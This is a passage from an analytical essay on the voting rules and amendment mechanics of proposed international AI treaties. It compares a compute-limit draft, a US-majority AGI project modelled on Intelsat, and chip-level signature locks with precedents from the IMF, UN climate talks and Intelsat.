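The obvious use of the Director-General's emergency power is to tighten a limit. If researchers found a much cheaper way to train powerful models, the Director-General could cut the limit that day. But either China or the United States could restore the old limit after a month by withholding approval. Article III does not specify whether the Director-General could then declare a new emergency and reimpose the cut.

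It is also uncertain whether an emergency cut would last the thirty days. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, which seem to include emergency cuts. According to the commentary, rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". On that reading, a hostile member could cancel the cut within hours. The power would then help mainly when both governments supported a cut but were slow to act.

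Article III does not restrict the emergency power to tightening limits. A Director-General could raise the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps arguing that a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, need about 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would finish a training run of 10²⁵ in about twelve days, so the model would already exist even if the old limit returned on day thirty.

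The American and Chinese inspectors are the best protection against this, because neither is obliged to approve the run. Even so, it would be safer if the emergency power could be used only to tighten the limits. A mistaken cut would set developers back a month, while a mistaken increase might be impossible to undo.

### Everyone else

The draft aims for worldwide membership, but parties outside the Council cannot vote on technical changes or amendments. The Council may invite some of them to join its discussions and receive sensitive information, but all of them must obey the resulting rules. For example, within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, they must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

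The agreement gives a small state less protection than most of the organisations compared so far. A single state can defeat an amendment under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention by voting against it, whereas a new limit under this agreement would take effect even if 190 states opposed it.

Countries outside the Council also could not withhold funding, as France and the Soviet Union successfully did at the UN in the 1960s, because only Council members fund the regular budget. Leaving would harm a country far more than leaving the International Whaling Commission harmed Japan, because the draft denies non-members the AI chips they would need for unsupervised development, and its enforcement measures range from sanctions to disrupting a country's AI projects.

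A US or Chinese veto might protect outside states from harmful changes when Washington and Beijing disagree, but not when they share an interest in keeping others behind. Together they could cap the world's production of AI chips under Article VI, or deny a country the machines to make its own chips. The technical body could also set lighter inspections for sensitive sites, including military ones. Scher and colleagues concede that this might damage support for the agreement if other states saw it as unfair. Unfairness was also a common complaint about the nuclear inspectors' state-level concept.

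They defend the small Council because it reflects where power lies. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and "limiting the number of parties required to modify it" makes the draft easier to adapt. They also expect other countries with "specific leverage over AI development" might get seats. The Netherlands, for instance, could ask for a seat before agreeing to join because it is home to ASML, the only manufacturer of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Kenya also signed the September statement but has no comparable leverage.

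This is a realistic account of how strong states bargain, and the Security Council veto arose in much the same way, but it is a poor answer to Mottley's complaint. Each new seat would also add another veto, so the existing members would have reason to keep the Council small.

### A limit that loosens by itself

A fixed limit on computation grows weaker over time even if everyone reads it the same way. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so developers need less computation to reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. A model trained next year with 10²⁴ operations will therefore be more capable than one trained with the same number today.

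At that rate, after *t* years the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP could at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the technical body would have to divide the limit by three every year.

| Years after the start | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth at the starting level of efficiency | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
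| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

A tenfold efficiency gain takes about two years and one month. A government that wanted the limit raised to 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore veto every cut and wait. By then, developers could build models under the old limit as capable as those the higher limit would have allowed at the start. The other government could not stop this, because it could veto changes to the limit but could not lower it alone. Soon after the fourth year, the limit needed to hold capability constant would drop below 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins.

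The draft restricts research on better algorithms to slow this down. Larger training runs may use only techniques on an approved list. The factor of three comes from years without such restrictions, so it probably overstates what would happen under the agreement. Nobody knows by how much, because enforcing the rules would depend on finding researchers who work in secret.

Additions to the approved list could relax the limit in practice. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If the technical body approved another technique that saved as much, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what had previously taken 7.2 × 10²⁴. This would have the same effect as raising the limit by a factor of 7.2, but the number in the treaty would not change. Either Council member could veto the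 technique, but it would first have to understand the technique's effect.

The exact threshold in the IMF's treaty kept its effect because 85% of the votes is the same share every year. A limit on computation can also be exact, but it is only a proxy for the capabilities the drafters want to prevent. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

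### Consensus over an objection

Both powers rely on the word "consensus", which has not always protected an objector. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for most decisions, so they make them by consensus. This did protect objectors in Copenhagen in 2009, when a handful of governments, including Bolivia, prevented the conference from adopting a political deal, and it only "took note" of the text.

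A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia opposed the main agreements. The conference president, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, heard its objection and declared the texts adopted, reasoning that consensus did not require unanimity or give one country a veto. Bolivia protested that this broke the rules, but no other government supported it, and the parties later applied the agreements.

In Doha in 2012, the chair declared decisions adopted while Russia was trying to object. Russia had more means of responding than Bolivia. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's permanent bodies, and this blocked that body's work for its whole two-week session.

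In a Council of two, a chair could not plausibly declare consensus over the objection of the United States or China. Half the Council would be opposed, and an agreement to halt superintelligence would achieve little unless both countries took part. But Article III does not define consensus, so if the Council grew to ten members, a chair might declare it over the objection of a single country such as the Netherlands, as Espinosa did with Bolivia.

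It would then matter whether a change was classified as a technical decision or an amendment. Article III gives each member an explicit veto over the technical body's decisions, but a member's protection against amendments depends only on the word "consensus". Amendment could therefore become the easier way to overrule one member, which is the reverse of what drafters usually intend. Defining consensus as the absence of any formal objection by a Council member would close this gap.

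### The case for acting quickly

Scher and colleagues have good reasons to let the technical body act quickly. A breakthrough in algorithms could make the limits inadequate with little warning, and a new kind of AI might need far fewer chips than current methods. The technology for verifying chip use is also at an early stage, so inspectors will have to change their methods as they learn. Ordinary amendments can be too slow. Congress took five years to approve the IMF's 2010 reform, and if algorithms improved threefold each year, they would improve 243-fold in that time.

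The authors also have reasons to write an exact number into the text. They point out that numerical limits prevent arguments over vague language, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a 150-kiloton explosion does not become more powerful from year to year, so that treaty did not need an official who could revise the cap.

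The case for changing limits quickly applies mainly to tightening them. Waiting a few months to raise a limit would delay some benefits of AI, but it would rarely create a danger. Yet the draft uses the same procedure for tightening and loosening, and because both powers must accept any lasting change, the one that prefers looser rules benefits most from deadlock.

### Who decides when to relax

The agreement is supposed to end eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want expert consensus that the methods work and strong controls on misuse, but they leave the details open. Terms such as "expert consensus" could prove as flexible as the word "economic" did at the World Bank, and under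 the draft the same two governments would apply them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a relaxation condition, which triggers a higher limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. He reviewed a range of agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with withdrawal by individual states.

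Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the real level of risk, leave states enough control, are easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. These criteria often conflict. A fixed expiry date is simple to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the final months preparing to resume or pressing governments not to renew. Any condition based on research would have a similar weakness, since companies with money at stake would try to satisfy its wording whether or not the danger had passed.

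A council of independent experts could follow the science more closely. Governments might let it decide, for example, whether ending the limits would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Finke objects that governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts, perhaps because they care more about unemployment or are simply more or less cautious. They would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. Governments could reduce the conflict by asking the experts narrower questions, such as whether anyone has solved a published list of technical problems. But researchers might solve every problem on the list and still miss a crucial one that it omitted.

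He recommends a fixed period of restrictions. States would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period it would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. This would give it years to study those conditions before it had to define them.

States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and Finke suggests requiring four months' notice. He bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months, because he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider begins to catch up. But governments can disagree about what counts as extraordinary, and he notes that the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

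A short notice period would also affect bargaining over the limit. If the United States could leave within four months, it could demand a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP as a condition of staying. China could make the same threat. Most other members could not, because the agreement would continue without them.

Finke's plan improves on the MIRI draft by giving the decision about safety to a body that has time to prepare for it. Much would still depend on that body's voting rule. If a decision needed the consent of both Washington and Beijing, either could keep the limits in place indefinitely, as a minority can with the whaling moratorium. If a majority could decide, the two governments might refuse to sign.

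## A joint AGI project on the Intelsat model

Governments that did not want to halt AI development could try to control it by building the most advanced systems together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches such a project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. A small group of democracies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Members would agree to ban the largest training runs outside the project. The United States would own 52% of the project and votes would be allocated by ownership, so the other members would rely on a two-thirds rule for "major decisions" to limit US control.

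The proposal's structure is modeled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. As in the proposal, the United States began with a majority of the votes, but its allies secured rules that kept it from deciding important matters alone.

### How Intelsat restrained its largest member

In 1962 an act of Congress established a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite system with other countries. The United States had the technology to build one by itself, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it wanted partners largely because a shared system would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries.

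Under the interim agreements of August 1964, COMSAT managed the system and a committee of investors supervised it. Each investor had votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists the first quotas: 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and smaller shares for fifteen others.

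The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was usually enough, so the United States could decide alone. But the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out fourteen exceptions, including the type of satellite, budgets, launches, contracts above $500,000 and the committee's rules of procedure. For all fourteen, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, which at first meant 73.5%.

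Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support on any of the fourteen. But if the committee had not decided within sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites, and for the type of satellite for the first global system. The four non-European members could then go ahead without Europe.

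This balance shifted as more states joined. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the quotas, and everyone else's shrank in proportion. The American share could fall to 0.83 × 61, or 50.6%, but no lower. The combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan could fall to about 7.1 points, too few to meet even the lower requirement with the United States. But newcomers could make up the shortfall, and with 17 points they could eventually replace the Europeans as America's partners on all fourteen matters. The Europeans had some control over this, because newcomers' quotas and terms of entry were among those matters.

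The United States could never meet the voting requirement alone, whatever its share, because the formula set the threshold above the largest member's vote. The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so it is hard to tell how much this helped the allies. The rule may have forced the United States to bargain, or the members may have already agreed.

### The permanent agreements of 1973

The allies accepted American control partly because the interim agreements promised a renegotiation. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference to consider them. European governments expected their technology to catch up by then and give them a stronger position.

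The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They first needed acceptance from two-thirds of the existing members, holding two-thirds of the quotas (United Nations, 1981). The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so the agreements that ended its majority could not have taken effect without its acceptance.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped each governor's share of the board's votes at 40% and divided any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could by itself block a decision by the first route, but it needed three other governors to block one by the second. COMSAT also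 lost the management of the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

The board's chairman decided whether a question was substantive or procedural. Governors could overrule him by a two-thirds vote, with one vote each, so the United States could not use its larger share to reclassify a question. The rule was weaker in the assembly of member states, where a simple majority settled such disputes, similar to the rule under Article 18 of the UN Charter.

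Members changed Intelsat's main voting rules openly, by negotiating a new treaty, but their commitment to a single global system weakened. The 1971 treaty still described a single system as the aim. However, it included a procedure for members that wanted separate satellites, and the assembly could respond only with a recommendation. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001. A vote in Intelsat became worth much less once states could get the same service elsewhere, and a vote in an AGI project would likewise lose its value if a member could build AGI outside it.

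### Who would hold two-thirds?

Forethought's proposed AGI project would have nine founding countries. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, while Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would get 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", mainly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would have no vote.

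The author calls the note work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". Still, the two-thirds rule is meant to be the main constraint on the United States, so it matters whether the numbers make it one.

If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other founders together hold 15, which is just enough. To defeat an American proposal, opponents would need more than 33.3 points, or about 69% of the votes the United States does not hold.

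But some of the equity may carry no votes, and this raises the American share:

| Equity that carries votes | Voting points | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | None |

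The United States has 52 voting points, so it holds two-thirds of the vote alone when the total is 78 or fewer. To prevent this, other countries must buy more than one of the 23 points if countries in good standing can vote, and more than 11 if they cannot.

It is unclear whether non-member countries in good standing would vote. Forethought's plan for distributing votes includes their 10%, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and instead offers these non-members a fraction of the profits and other benefits.

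Because the project would sell equity in stages, the United States might hold two-thirds of the votes by itself at the start. At that point the project would be choosing an AI company to work with and deciding what values to give its models, which could be hard to change later. Sales of equity are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could use its ordinary majority to sell to companies first, and the equity they bought would not carry votes.

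Amendments count as major decisions, but a state with two-thirds of the votes could still amend the treaty alone. At the IMF, three-fifths of the members must also accept an amendment, so even a state with 85% of the votes could not pass one alone.

The main text of Forethought's proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. This would solve much of the problem, because the United States would need at least five allies and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement, probably by oversight. If governments signed that version, the allies could cite the main text only as background to the negotiations. A court might decline to consult such background, as the International Court of Justice did in its 1950 opinion on UN admission.

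The allies could also argue that "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all the equity, including the part without votes. The United States would then always need 14.7 more points, and if only the founders could vote, it would have to get them from allies who hold 15 between them. Any ally with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. That would give almost every founder a veto, whereas the other reading would let the United States act alone.

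Intelsat's 1964 formula would avoid both extremes. If a major decision required the largest member's votes plus 12.5% of the total, the United States would always need other members' support. If only the founders voted, it would need allies holding slightly more than half of the other founders' votes.

### Deciding what counts as major

The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including the choice of AI company, constraints on the AI's values, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers it learns in training and needs to run), and enforcement. Major decisions "include" these nine, so others could also count as major. Decisions that are not major need an ordinary majority.

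The draft treaty has no rule on who decides whether a proposal is major. The natural reading is that classifying a proposal is an ordinary decision, so the United States could do it alone. In the UN General Assembly, a simple majority can also classify proposals, but it takes many states to form one.

The United States could use this power without openly breaking the rules. For example, it could argue that using a new model for AI research inside the project does not count as deploying it, even though this might be the most important use of all. It could treat a much larger contract with the same company as a continuation of the original choice. It could also put pressure on a member by delaying that member's purchases of advanced chips and calling the delay administration rather than enforcement.

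The list of major decisions in Forethought's draft leaves out some important subjects, including budgets, the rules of procedure and the size of the project's own training runs. Intelsat's fourteen matters included the first two, so its largest member could not change them alone.

The limit on training outside the project has the same problem. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, only if the project approved and could check that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research. Any change to the limit as algorithms improve is "up to" the project. Neither the limit nor individual approvals appear on the list, so 52% of the votes would apparently be enough to change the limit or approve a model.

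The United States could lower the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP, then approve its own companies' training runs and refuse its allies'. It could also raise the limit to 10²⁸, which would let American companies train much larger models without the project's permission and reduce the value of everyone else's votes. Opponents could argue that changing a number in the treaty is an amendment and needs a two-thirds majority, but the words "up to" would make that difficult to argue.

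A lower limit could also affect countries that have not joined, because they stay in good standing only if they have not tried to exceed it without permission. The project needs a two-thirds majority to decide whether a country is in good standing, but only a simple majority to change the limit.

Forethought defends the American majority on the reasonable ground that, without it, the United States might build AGI alone, leaving the allies with no votes at all. Allies also have influence that does not depend on votes. The Dutch government, for instance, could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. Such influence may help explain why a project would often reach agreement without a vote, as Intelsat did.

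But that influence may not last. Forethought notes that the United States would depend less on its allies once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The draft treaty promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated when the allies expected to be stronger, but the allies might be much weaker if an American-led project had just built AGI. The draft does not specify what happens if the talks fail.

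### Splitting the model between governments

Because a majority could interpret the voting rules to suit itself, Forethought also suggests physical safeguards. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so any four could block decryption.

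Here the United States would count as one founder out of nine, despite holding 52% of the equity, so six allies could unlock the model without it. Washington would probably reject that, though governments could require the American part plus five others to unlock it.

Splitting the weights works best for a model in storage. To use the model, the project must decrypt the weights in a data centre, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. If the American government seized a data centre while the model was running, it might not need its allies' consent to use it.

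The main text therefore also proposes kill switches in the data centres, with access for the leaders of every founding member. It does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the project despite having hardly any votes. If several leaders had to act together, the United States might disconnect the switches first. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the split weights, so governments would have to add both.

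### Chips that count signatures

Governments could also build voting rules into the chips that train and run AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. The processor could verify how someone was using the chip and block uses that broke a set of rules.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how governments might control the rules installed on chips. Each approving government would use its own digital key to sign the changes it accepted. The chips would install new rules only if enough governments had signed them.

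In the simplest version, every approver must sign, so each has a veto. But a new restriction needs the consent of the government least worried about AI, so the rules can only be as strict as that government wants.

Alternatively, the chips could require signatures from *k* of *n* governments to accept a change. As with treaty amendments, blocking a change then takes *n* − *k* + 1 governments, or four if six of nine must sign. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. They expect major powers to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise agree on rules that slowed the type of chip or model that one country mainly used.

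This kind of lock would prevent some of the informal changes that have weakened treaty safeguards. The Security Council stopped treating an abstention as a veto, but if a chip needs six signatures to accept a change, a missing signature would always block it. If every change needed the same number of signatures, a majority also could not avoid the threshold by calling a change minor.

The lock is fair only if the keys are distributed fairly. Aarne and Petrie allow for some governments to have more votes than others. If the AGI project distributed signing power by equity, and counted only the founders' equity, the chips would accept any change the United States signed, even if no other government did.

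### What a chip cannot decide

A chip can count the operations in a training run and check roughly where it is, how large its cluster is and which version of the rules it has installed. But it cannot determine whether a country is in good standing or whether an AI system is "beneficial", another term in Forethought's draft. Misuse is especially hard to detect, because it often depends on what people do with the results of a computation.

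Suppose the rules block any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the model passes a safety test. The chips could enforce the limit and check that an authorised tester had signed the result, but not whether the test was any good. Programmers would also have to decide whether further training of an existing model counted as a new run or towards the old run's total. Members could still disagree about what the rule meant, but the chips would enforce the programmers' reading.

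Chips would also install any change signed with enough keys, even if the treaty didn't allow it. If six governments signed a change that legally needed all nine, chips set to accept six signatures would install it. The other three might win a legal case long after the change had taken effect.

One possible answer is to limit future rules in advance. A ban on rules that unfairly disadvantage a particular state is very hard to write in terms a chip can check. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet, which would let the rules become looser but never stricter, would be easier. Making updates voluntary could be enough, because chip owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. But then nobody could make them repair a security flaw or accept a new restriction if AI proved more dangerous than expected.

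### The cost of locking in a mistake

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules should expire, perhaps after three months, so that users have to install corrections. If the approvers did not agree on new rules in time, the chips would shut down. A government could exploit this by refusing to sign anything until the others met its demands.

If the approvers deadlocked over new rules, a majority of them could extend the old ones. But this would keep any mistakes in the old rules in force for as long as the deadlock lasted. If extensions needed only a few signatures, a small group could also publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for use in its own data centres. Requiring a majority would make this harder. The devices that hold the signing keys could also keep a record to prevent conflicting signatures, although the details still need research.

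Chips could instead fall back on basic rules that still allow small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, since no majority could take those uses away. They expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions.

The most dangerous mistake would be a security flaw that only one government knew about. That government could free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign the repair for everyone else, leaving its rivals restricted. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

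They use a simple model of two rival powers to ask when breaking an agreement would pay. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning a race to develop AI is worth *U*. The chance that the race ends in catastrophe is *p*, and *q* is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0. Breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

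*U* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *q* is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. These values are guesses, and the model probably overstates the stability of agreements somewhat, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. But the model shows why a broken lock is so dangerous. A government whose rivals could not quickly unlock their own chips might have a much better than even chance of winning.

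For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable to use the chips only to verify what each side is doing. If one side cheated, the others could respond at once, because their own chips would not restrict them. But such an agreement could collapse very suddenly into an unrestricted race. It would also give outvoted members of a joint project evidence that the majority had broken a rule, but no way to stop it.
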